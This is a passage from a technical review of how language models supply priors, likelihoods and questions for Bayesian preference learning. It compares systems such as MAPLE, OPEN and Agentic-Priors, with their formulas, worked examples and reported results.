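Here $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all answers are equally likely, and $m$ is the number of hidden variables. The threshold is −0.693, which is $-H$ for an even split between two answers. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, the system can stop once one answer reaches about 67 per cent. Stopping early saves work, but the system also stops when it is confident in a wrong answer, even if earlier actions would have revealed the error.

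### Weights on a fixed set of concepts

In *MAPLE*, Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025) had a language model set weights rather than write hypotheses. In their route-planning test, a preference function $\omega$ assigns a weight to each of ten concepts, such as speed, safety and scenery, and scores a route by its weighted sum. A user might say she is planning a weekend drive with her family and would enjoy the views. The language model converts this into weights several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.

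MAPLE turns these samples into a distribution over all possible weights:

$$P(\omega \mid F_l) \propto \exp\left(-\beta_l\,\bar{d}(\omega)\right)$$

$F_l$ is what the user has said, $\bar{d}(\omega)$ is the average distance between $\omega$ and the sampled weights, and $\beta_l$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user then compares pairs of routes, and the posterior is

$$P(\omega \mid F_h, F_l) \propto P(F_h \mid \omega)\,P(\omega \mid F_l)$$

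where $F_h$ contains her choices. The likelihood $P(F_h \mid \omega)$ assumes that she usually prefers the route with the higher score, and more reliably so when the gap is large. If she explains a choice or adds a detail, such as that her car is electric, the language model takes this into account as well.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried asking the language model to give a range for each weight, then assigning zero probability to values outside that range. This version performed worse, and unlike the distance formula, it can permanently rule out the correct weights.

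To choose a question, MAPLE calculates for each pair of routes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[1 - \max(p_\omega,\, 1 - p_\omega)\right]$$

where $p_\omega$ is the probability that the user prefers the first route if $\omega$ is right. The score is highest when each plausible $\omega$ rates the routes about equally, which tends to select pairs that are hard for the user to compare. In the route-planning test, simulated users could answer about 64 per cent of all questions but only 43 per cent of those with the highest scores. MAPLE therefore has a language model go through the top-scoring questions and pick the first one it judges the user able to answer, based on her earlier comments about difficulty. This raised the share to 58 per cent.

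Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE against B-REX, a Bayesian method that learns only from comparisons, on route planning and on a simulated household robot. MAPLE did better on both tasks. In route planning, the gap narrowed with more comparisons, as one would expect if MAPLE's advantage came from the prior.

MAPLE's results depended on the choice of language model. On the household task, after five comparisons, B-REX predicted 82 per cent of the user's choices correctly, and MAPLE with Mistral-7B, a small open model, predicted 92 per cent. MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini predicted 83 per cent, but its behaviour fell short of the best possible by 3.90, compared with 1.40 for B-REX. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to badly wrong weights for certain instructions. A poor prior can therefore make an agent behave worse than one that, like B-REX, has no language input.

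In route planning, more comparisons hardly changed the relative sizes of MAPLE's weights. Mahmud and colleagues take this as a sign that language alone had already got the weights nearly right. It could also mean that the prior was too strong for the comparisons to correct the remaining errors. Every user in these tests was a program, so the results don't show how well MAPLE would handle real people's descriptions of what they want.

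### Picking out the features that matter

A related problem is that a robot can often measure many things without information about which ones the person cares about. *Masked IRL*, by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), uses language to narrow them down. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. The user demonstrates a path and says, for example, "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant, and training penalises the reward function if its output changes when the other numbers do.

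In simulation, a standard method that also used the instructions but had no such marks needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the unmarked numbers, which worked with perfect marks but did poorly with the language model's imperfect ones, because the reward function could no longer use any number the model had wrongly left unmarked. Such mistakes do less harm under the penalty, since strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh it.

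Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, combine speech with physical corrections, such as a driver turning the wheel while saying "Stay away from the cones!". For each feature $i$ of the driving, such as distance to cones, a language model judges whether the remark concerns it, suggests a change $\mu_i$ to its weight, and states its confidence. The program then updates the weight $\theta_i$:

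$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

$\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the physical correction changed the feature. $\Lambda_i$ is the prior's resistance to change, which is low for features the remark concerns. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is large when the language model outputs a low confidence, so the update then depends mostly on the physical correction. At full confidence the variance is zero, and the robot adds $\mu_i$ to the weight regardless of what the driver did with the wheel.

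The method therefore depends on the language model's confidence being well calibrated. Abi Nader and colleagues state this as an assumption and leave tests with deliberately distorted confidence to future work.

The user study also shows why simulated users can be misleading. In simulation, using only the language model's suggested changes worked about as well as the full method. When 15 non-experts taught a simulated car, the average error was 0.57 with language alone, 0.58 with physical corrections alone and 0.46 with both. The simulated users had mentioned features directly, whereas real people often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not match any single feature.

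MAPLE, Masked IRL and QuickLAP mostly choose among features that the designers supplied. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that can also create new ones. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can write code for a new feature (distance to the laptop), broaden it to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. In seven navigation scenarios, each needing a different combination of these edits, FLEX scored at least 0.91 out of 1, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. The paper reports that the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for "personal or counterintuitive" ones, which are also the ones a designer is most likely to miss.

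### Errors in the prior and errors in the likelihood

A language model can supply a bad prior or a bad likelihood, and more evidence affects the two differently. For two hypotheses, A and B, and independent observations $d_1, \dots, d_n$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(d_1 \mid A)}{P(d_1 \mid B)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(d_n \mid A)}{P(d_n \mid B)}$$

Bayes' rule uses the prior once but a new likelihood for every observation, so consistent errors in the likelihoods compound. Suppose guess A is true but the prior odds favour guess B by 20 to 1. If each observation favours A by 2 to 1, A is ahead after five. Now suppose the prior odds are even, but the language model wrongly scores each observation as favouring B by 2 to 1. After five observations the odds are 32 to 1 against A, and each further error of this size doubles them.

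LAIP and AutoToM can make this second kind of error because they take their likelihoods from a language model. Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. AutoToM's prompts also contain a theory of human behaviour in which actions that conflict with a person's beliefs are very unlikely unless she is trying to hinder someone. The designers wrote this theory by hand, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner needs.

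Language models appear to make this sort of assumption even without such a prompt. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of real human choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to expected value theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people did. The same was true when the models simulated people's choices.

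For a preference learner, this is an error in the likelihood. Suppose a traveller pays 40 euros extra to make a 200-euro ticket refundable, although she cancels only 5 per cent of her trips. The refund is worth 10 euros to her on average, and she pays more because she dislikes the thought of losing the fare. An assistant that assumes she maximises expected value would infer that she expects to cancel at least 20 per cent of the time. Each further refundable ticket she buys would make it more confident, and it might start avoiding good fares because it predicts she will not use them.

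Liu, Geng and colleagues also found that the preferences the models inferred from people's choices correlated strongly with those that human observers inferred. People, too, tend to assume that others act rationally. Written language may therefore contain people's mistakes about each other along with the assumptions a learner needs. For the same reason, a person checking the agent's conclusions may find them sensible and miss the error.

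LAIP's second study could not have detected whether a language model overestimates human rationality. Its benchmark was a program that assumed a nearly rational diner, so a model with this bias would score well.

Newer models may be better, though the evidence is indirect. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, a 2025 paper, compared how people and language models judged the expected payoffs of games. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came closer than other models to both people's judgements and the game-theoretic optimum. But judging a game is different from predicting what a person will choose, and for some games no model reproduced the variation in people's judgements. A likelihood depends on that variation because it must account for how often people choose something other than the most sensible option.

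## OPEN: a language model seeds the questions and Bayes' rule does the updating

Errors in a likelihood compound with every observation, so keeping the language model out of the updating may be safer. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPEN, a system that does this. OPEN learns which news articles a person would like to read by asking her to choose between two options at a time. GPT-4 supplies the topics and puts the questions into words, while a small statistical program selects what to ask and updates its estimate of her preferences from the answers.

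### From a ranking to a prior

GPT-4 first lists ten topics that might affect which article someone reads, such as politics, science or food, and ranks them from most to least likely to be of interest. Each topic $i$ has a weight $\theta_i$, which is positive if the person likes the topic and negative if she avoids it. The prior over each weight is a normal distribution:

$$\theta_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ (w_i s)^2\right), \qquad w_i = 1.2 - 0.12\,i$$

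Here $s$ is a base spread shared by all topics, and $i$ is the topic's place in the ranking. Handa and colleagues assume that important topics have more effect on people's choices, so they give those topics a wider range of possible weights. The paper does not state whether $i$ starts at 0 or 1. If it starts at 0, the last topic has a tenth of the first topic's spread. If it starts at 1, the last topic has no spread, so no answer could move its weight from zero.

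The prior is centred on zero for every topic, so GPT-4 determines which topics matter but not the direction of the user's preferences. The prompt also tells it to leave out topics on which the user's preference would be obvious. As a result, the program initially gives each article in any pair a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and its first recommendation is random. *Agentic-Priors*, by contrast, takes both the direction and the size of each preference from a language model.

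The zero centre also limits the harm GPT-4 can do, since OPEN cannot start with weights that favour technology and penalise sport for everyone. GPT-4's bias can still affect how fast the program learns. One answer shifts a weight roughly in proportion to its variance, so if $i$ starts at 0, the last topic's weight initially moves about a hundredth as far as the first's. Someone who cares mainly about the last topic will have to answer more questions before the weights reflect that preference. Someone who mostly wants chess news has a worse problem if chess is not among the ten topics, because OPEN will never ask about it.

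### Choosing a question and learning from the answer

The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options:

$$P(a \text{ over } b \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot \phi(a) - \theta \cdot \phi(b))}}$$

The vector $\phi(a)$ records which topics option $a$ covers, so $\theta \cdot \phi(a)$ is the sum of the person's weights for those topics. As in MAPLE, her choice is more predictable when the gap between the two options' sums is wider.

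Each option in a question combines two of the ten topics, which makes 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs. OPEN picks the pair with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[\theta] - \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\, H[\theta \mid y, q]$$

$H[\theta]$ is the entropy of the program's current beliefs about the weights, and $H[\theta \mid y, q]$ is the entropy after answer $y$ to question $q$. The formula averages over the possible answers because the program has to choose the question before the reply arrives. GPT-4 then turns the chosen pair into a question, with an invented article to illustrate each option.

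Calculating the distribution exactly is impractical with ten continuous weights, so OPEN uses a particle filter, which represents the distribution with a sample. Each member of the sample, called a persona, is one set of weights the reader might have. Suppose there are only four personas, and OPEN asks the reader whether she would prefer an article on science and politics or one on sport and politics. Politics is in both articles, so it cancels out, and she chooses the one on science.

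| Persona's weight for science | Persona's weight for sport | Probability of choosing science | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| +1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. The average weight for science rises from 0 to 0.38, and the average for sport falls to −0.38. The predicted chance that she would again choose science over sport rises from 50 to about 65 per cent. OPEN then fits a normal distribution to the reweighted personas and draws a new sample from it, so that a few personas do not end up with all the weight.

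In this example, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.76 whichever answer she gives, so the expected information gain is 0.24 bits. The gain is greatest when the personas make confident, conflicting predictions. It is zero when every persona is indifferent between the options, because neither answer would favour one persona over another. MAPLE's score, however, is highest when every persona is indifferent.

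### What the user study found

Handa and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States on the online platform Prolific and assigned about 40 to each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The conditions differed in how the questions were chosen and in whether the Bayesian program or GPT-4 predicted the 15 choices.

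The researchers measured time-integrated delta accuracy. After each answer, they calculated how much accuracy on the 15 pairs had risen since the start, and they added up these gains over the conversation. A method that improves early therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same accuracy late.

OPEN scored highest when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. The program's predictions improved more than GPT-4's when both used the same answers to OPEN's questions. The program also learned more from OPEN's questions than from pairwise questions chosen by GPT-4. Its predictions were significantly worse when participants had to interpret the comparisons as raw lists of feature values instead of in GPT-4's wording.

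GPT-4 made far better predictions from answers to its own open-ended questions than from answers to pairwise ones, including those chosen by OPEN. An open-ended answer can mention chess, or explain that someone follows politics only during elections. OPEN's program cannot use such an answer because it accepts only a choice between A and B. The complete OPEN system still scored higher than GPT-4 did with open-ended questions. Some participants also found the open-ended questions repetitive, and one felt the chatbot had "its own 'agenda'". Handa and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 relying too much on its prior over people's preferences.

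The measure favours OPEN in one respect because it subtracts each method's starting accuracy. Good initial guesses about which articles are popular don't count towards a predictor's score, and they leave it less room to improve. OPEN's prior contains no such guesses. The results show that OPEN learned faster, but not that its predictions were the most accurate after five minutes.

Handa and colleagues found that the weights OPEN had learned predicted participants' choices better than the participants' own rankings of the ten topics did.

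### Who should do the updating

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can update by themselves. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and was then told which flight the user chose. Each simulated user had one of five levels of preference for each feature, from strongly favouring low values to strongly favouring high ones. Excluding the user with no preferences left 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

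They compared the language models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users and applies Bayes' rule exactly. Guessing at random would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best untrained model | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
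| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% |

Most untrained models barely improved after the first round, and Gemma did no better with 30 rounds. Part of the problem was turning preferences into recommendations. Even when the prompt included the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of what the user wanted, Gemma recommended the right flight only 38 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose from 37 to 48 per cent when the researchers asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and had a program choose the flight from those ratings. This is close to OPEN's division of labour, except that Gemma still did the updating.

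Surprisingly, the last two rows of the table show that imitating the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong, worked better than training on the right answers. A plausible explanation is that the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so a model cannot learn how to infer it, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far. Random mistakes did not have the same benefit. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the correct answers with wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45 per cent.

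The prior of the teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, mattered less than its updating. Gemma reached 76 per cent when the teacher started from equal probabilities, which matched the simulated users. It reached 71 per cent when the teacher started from Gemma's own prior, and 66 per cent when the teacher started from the reverse of that prior.

By contrast, when 500 real people stated their preferences and then chose flights, the untrained models predicted their choices well from the start but did not improve. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because real travellers have predictable tastes, such as wanting cheaper flights. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that untrained models often fall back on rules of thumb like this one. Such a model's strengths are roughly the opposite of OPEN's. Its first guess is good for a typical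 traveller, but it learns little about an unusual one. Consistent with this, untrained Gemma was less accurate for simulated users whose preferences were further from its prior.

The models trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant also predicted real people's choices better than it did. Participants did not always choose in line with their stated preferences, and the Bayesian Assistant handles this poorly because it treats each set of preferences as either compatible with a choice or not. One careless choice can therefore rule out the right set. A likelihood that allows for mistakes, such as OPEN's, should reduce this problem, so the result is weak evidence against explicit updating in general.

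A stronger argument for training the language model is that some tasks have too many possible preferences for a program to list. Qiu and colleagues tested the flight-trained models on a shopping task with real products, where users wanted things like a machine-washable shirt. After five rounds, the flight-trained Gemma was 73 per cent accurate, compared with 54 per cent before training and 84 per cent for a version trained directly on shopping. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers left open whether larger models, or those trained to reason in words, would benefit as much.

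A model can imitate good recommendations without having good beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the trained versions of Gemma with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant made the same recommendation as that program 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. Its decoded beliefs about the user were also closer to the program's. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred these beliefs into the other version, its recommendations became more Bayesian, but not to the same level. The remaining gap suggests that training on the Bayesian Assistant had also improved how the model used its beliefs. They could also insert a chosen prior about the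 user, but no single layer carried the whole effect, whereas in OPEN a designer can read or change the ten weights directly.

### Letting people edit the inferences

Because the weights are explicit, the user can also correct them. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions, and compares the options on each one. For films, the ten dimensions include emotional depth and humour. After each choice, the system shows the person what it infers about her preferences on three dimensions, for example that she loves highly emotional films. Some participants could keep or remove each inference, and others could change it on a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

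The system averages these responses into a vector $\bar\theta$, with one number per dimension, and fits the person's weights by

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[-\log P(\text{choices} \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term is small when the weights explain her choices. The other two together act as a normal prior centred on $\frac{\mu}{\lambda + \mu}\bar\theta$. With $\mu = 0$ the centre is zero, as in OPEN, and a larger $\mu$ moves the centre towards what she has endorsed. The direction of preference therefore comes from the person, not the language model.

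Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a feedback prior, although the feedback comes from the same session as the choices. The system derives each inference it displays from a choice that also appears in the first term. If someone keeps every inference without reading it, her choices count twice even though she has added no information.

In one study, 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. The table shows changes, in percentage points, in accuracy on choices left out of the fitting. The first row compares the named dimensions with ten random directions, and the other two show the effect of editing the named dimensions.

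| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, no editing | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change inferences on a five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The gain in the first row does not depend on the dimensions having names. Principal components analysis, which finds the main directions of variation without labelling them, predicted about as well on films and somewhat less well on dilemmas. The language model mainly helps by describing the dimensions in words that people can respond to. Feedback helped most after the first few choices, and less as people made more choices.

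The −0.7 for films is indistinguishable from zero, yet participants in that condition clearly favored the preference profiles that used their feedback over those that did not. A person's approval of an edited profile is therefore poor evidence that it will predict what she does, and a designer should also test it on later choices. Participants could correct only what the system showed them, so a viewer who cared about something outside the ten dimensions could not add it.

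## Agentic-Priors: stated trade-offs as a prior for a new user's choices

OPEN's prior favours no direction of preference. *Agentic-Priors*, an October 2026 paper by Bruno Arcanjo, Zhaoxing Li and Sebastian Stein, uses a language model's estimates to supply one. Their method, also called Agentic-Priors, prompts the model for trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and converts the answers into the centre of a prior.

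### Why the model gives prices and not coefficients

The prior covers the coefficients of a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of options. Train (2003), in *Logit*, describes logit as by far the most widely used model of choices between distinct options. Each option $j$ has a list of attributes $x_j$, such as price and travel time, and the coefficients $\beta$ give the utility that one unit of each attribute adds or removes. The probability that a person picks option $j$ out of $J$ is

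$$P(j) = \frac{e^{x_j \cdot \beta}}{\sum_{l=1}^{J} e^{x_l \cdot \beta}}$$

In an example from TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, driving alone, sharing a ride and taking public transport have utilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3. Their exponentials are 0.61, 0.22 and 0.05, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 69, 25 and 6 per cent. Adding 1 to all three utilities leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between utilities. Doubling the utilities changes them to about 88, 12 and 1 per cent.

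The formula assumes that a choice also depends on influences the modeller can't see, which it treats as random noise. Modellers can't tell from choices alone whether preferences are strong and the noise is large, or preferences are weak and the noise is small. They therefore fix the scale of the noise at 1, as the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* lecture slides explain. A coefficient then measures an attribute's weight relative to the noise and has no natural unit, so a language model has no basis for estimating a coefficient when prompted for it.

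The ratio of the time and cost coefficients does have a unit, francs per minute. Bierlaire (2026), in *Estimation of a multinomial logit model*, fitted the model to 6,768 answers from a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground railway in Switzerland that respondents compared with ordinary trains and cars. With both attributes on the same scale, the coefficient was −1.278 for time and −1.084 for cost. Their ratio is 1.18 francs per minute, or about 71 francs per hour. People write about what an hour of their time is worth far more often than they write about logit coefficients.

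### Converting 30 francs an hour

For each new user, Agentic-Priors sends one prompt to Qwen3-32B, a fairly small language model with downloadable weights. The prompt describes the choice and can include a short profile, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class. For Swissmetro, it asks for three amounts: what the traveller would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to take an ordinary train, or a car, instead of Swissmetro if time and cost were identical. A program converts each answer $a_k$ into a coefficient:

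$$\beta_k^{\text{raw}} = \delta_k\, c_{\text{ref}}\, \frac{a_k}{u_k}$$

Here $u_k$ converts the units, and $\delta_k$ is −1 for attributes the user would pay to reduce and +1 for the rest. The reference coefficient $c_{\text{ref}}$ sets how much utility one franc is worth. Arcanjo and colleagues set it to 1, which makes the cost coefficient −1 per franc. If the language model answers 30 francs an hour, the time coefficient is

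$$\beta_{\text{time}}^{\text{raw}} = -1 \times 1 \times \frac{30}{60} = -0.5 \text{ per minute}$$

so a minute of travel takes away as much utility as half a franc. An answer of 71 francs, the figure from Bierlaire's estimates, would give −1.18.

Using these numbers directly would make the forecasts far too confident. Suppose a faster train saves 60 minutes and costs 80 francs more. The hour is worth 30 francs to the traveller, so the faster train leaves her 50 francs worse off. With a utility difference of −50, the formula gives a probability of almost zero that she will choose it. The program prevents this in a second step, by measuring each attribute in standard deviations, rescaling the coefficients to match, and dividing them all by the standard deviation of cost. If that standard deviation is 80 francs, the difference shrinks from −50 to −0.625, and the faster train's probability becomes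 35 per cent.

The traveller still values an hour at 30 francs. The rescaling changes only how consistently her choices follow that value, and the designers' choice of $c_{\text{ref}}$, not the language model, determines that consistency.

The conversion requires an attribute with a meaningful price. The public version of one credit card dataset disguises the actual fees and rates, so the language model instead rates each feature, such as a low annual fee compared with a high one, from −100 to +100. The program then divides the rating by 100.

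### How wide to make the prior

The rescaled answers form the centre $\mu$ of a normal distribution:

$$\beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The identity matrix $I$ gives every coefficient the same spread, $\sigma$, and makes the coefficients uncorrelated. With $\sigma = 1$, averaging over the spread raises the forecast for the faster train from 35 to about 39 per cent. Each observed choice then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, with the logit formula as the likelihood.

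Arcanjo and colleagues also tried to get the spread from the language model, either by asking it for a plausible range for each amount or by asking it for the amounts eight times and measuring how much the answers varied. The table shows log-loss (lower is better) for 100 Swissmetro travellers.

| Source of the spread | No choices seen | One choice | Six choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ranges | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.842 |
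| Stated ranges, 16 times wider | 0.975 | 0.841 | 0.618 |
| Variation across eight answers | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.765 |
| Fixed by the researchers, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.624 |

With the stated ranges, the prior was so narrow that six choices hardly changed it. The program learned as fast as it did with the fixed spread only after the researchers widened the ranges about 16-fold, and by then its initial forecasts were much worse. The prior built from the eight answers gave good initial forecasts but was again too narrow for the program to learn enough from the choices. A model's answers can all fall between 28 and 32 francs even if travellers differ far more than that.

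The researchers therefore set the spread themselves. They chose $\sigma = 1$ using a separate group of 100 Swissmetro travellers, which gives the method a slight advantage on Swissmetro, and used the same value for every dataset. A single spread also assigns the same uncertainty to a reasonable estimate and a wild guess. For example, the credit-card prompt asks how desirable "conditional reward program 3" is without describing the programme, yet the answer gets the same spread as the answer about a low annual fee.

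### AutoElicit and the other rivals

The closest earlier method comes from Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, who wanted priors for the simple linear models that doctors use. A language model first rephrases two human-written instructions, one giving it a role and one describing the task, ten times each. For each of the 100 combinations, it then gives a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for every coefficient, and the program mixes the results:

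$$p(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\theta \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

The weights $\pi_k$ are random and sum to 1. Disagreement between the answers makes this prior wider, and so do large stated standard deviations.

Capstick and colleagues tested AutoElicit on six prediction tasks. One used private records of urinary infections among 78 people in a dementia study, which the language models could not have memorised. With its prior, the predictor reached its best accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformed prior.

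They also checked whether a language model uses its stated beliefs when it makes predictions directly. The coefficients they recovered from GPT-3.5-turbo's direct predictions differed from the ones it had stated and were often close to zero. Its updating matched Bayes' rule on only one of the two datasets that allowed a reliable comparison. An explicit prior may therefore use more of what the model has learned than direct prediction does.

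Arcanjo and colleagues adapted AutoElicit to choices and compared it with their own method on seven public datasets. Six are surveys of hypothetical choices, and the seventh, London, records real trips. They drew 100 test users from each dataset, held back three of each user's choices for testing and revealed the others one at a time, repeating this in five random orders. For in-context learning, the same language model predicts the choices directly from the user's profile. The hierarchical Bayes prior comes from the choices of everyone outside the test group, between 284 and 1,204 people per dataset. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly at the cold start.

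| | Uninformed | AutoElicit | In-context learning, with profile | Agentic-Priors, no profile | Agentic-Priors, with profile | Hierarchical Bayes, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 44.1 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 48.9 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
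| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With a profile, Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than the uninformed prior on all seven datasets, by between 5 and 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on Swissmetro and London trips, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would score 35 and 25 per cent. The uninformed prior averages over travellers who like high fares and travellers who dislike them, so it often predicts an option with an extreme price or travel time that few people want in practice. Measured against random guessing, the gains are about 28 and 37 points.

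Log-loss improved less. For electric cars it fell from 0.697 to 0.689, while giving each option a 50% probability would score 0.693. For Chinese car buyers it was slightly worse than with the uninformed prior, though not significantly. The method often picked the right option without giving it a very useful probability.

With a profile, Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on London trips, electric cars and beer, but less accurate on Swissmetro. The comparison may be a little unfair to AutoElicit, which does not use the language model to set priors for constants such as a general liking for driving or for buying no beer. Arcanjo and colleagues followed the original code and gave these constants a fixed prior centred on zero. The constants matter a great deal for London trips and beer, but Swissmetro also has them, and AutoElicit did best there.

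In-context learning was less accurate on six datasets, significantly so on two, and never significantly better. Hierarchical Bayes performed better on every dataset, though not always significantly.

Changing the language model made little difference to accuracy. On Swissmetro, six of seven other models, with between 8 and 31 billion parameters, came within two points of Qwen3-32B. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, stated trade-offs involving implausibly large amounts of money. Its accuracy was only five points lower, but its log-loss rose from 0.853 to about 1.95, far worse than the uninformed prior's 1.092. The researchers did not test the much larger models available in 2026.

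### What a profile adds

Most of the prior's value comes from what the language model has learned about the task. Without a profile, every user gets the same prompt (about "a US car buyer", for example), and this generic prompt did at least as well as a personal profile on four of the seven datasets. Profiles raised accuracy by 15 points on London trips, 8 on beer and 7 on Swissmetro. They lowered it by 3 points on credit cards, a small but significant loss.

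The contents of the profiles probably explain much of this pattern. The London profiles include car ownership, a driving licence and free travel passes, which limit how a person can travel. The beer profiles record how often someone buys beer, and one test user never does. The credit-card profiles contain only age, gender and income. Hierarchical Bayes also gained little from profiles except on London trips and beer, so most of these characteristics may be poor predictors of what people choose.

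A language model can also infer too much from a description. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between pairs of Hong Kong hotel rooms for a user, then fitted a logit model to 240 choices. With no description of the user, the choices implied that access to the hotel's club was worth between 849 and 1,874 Hong Kong dollars a night, compared with 437 for human guests in an earlier study. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the figure for Gemini-3.1-Pro rose to about 92,600 dollars, although no room cost more than 3,200. For a student on a tight budget, the same model chose the cheaper room every time.

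The 92,600 dollars should not be taken literally, because the calculation divides by the price coefficient and gives very large results when price hardly affects the choice. The descriptions were also blunt, and the models were making choices rather than stating amounts. Even so, if one sentence can change a model's choices this much, a profile could move the centre of a prior well past the actual person's preferences.

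### Why the advantage shrinks

Because the prior counts only once, a few observed choices can outweigh it, and a learner with an uninformed prior soon catches up. On London trips, electric cars and beer, a single observed choice closed the accuracy gap between Agentic-Priors and the uninformed prior, though a gap in log-loss remained. One trip probably reveals a lot about whether a Londoner usually drives. On Swissmetro, American cars and credit cards, Agentic-Priors was still 2 to 4 points ahead at the last step that all users reached.

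Agentic-Priors also learned more slowly than hierarchical Bayes. To find out why, Arcanjo and colleagues swapped the two methods' prior covariances. A prior's covariance describes how much each coefficient varies between people and which coefficients vary together. At the cold start, the swap changed the accuracy of Agentic-Priors by at most 2 points, so its initial disadvantage came from the trade-offs the language model had stated. The covariance mattered much more once choices came in. After 11 credit-card choices, Agentic-Priors was 70.9 per cent accurate with its own covariance and 77.5 per cent accurate with the one from hierarchical Bayes. Hierarchical Bayes itself was 77.9 per cent accurate.

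The equal and unrelated spreads are a handicap because preferences tend to be correlated. A shopper who pays extra for beer with a low-carbon label may well value a water-saving label too. With a covariance fitted to other shoppers, evidence about one label can also change the estimate for the other, whereas Agentic-Priors has to learn about each label separately.

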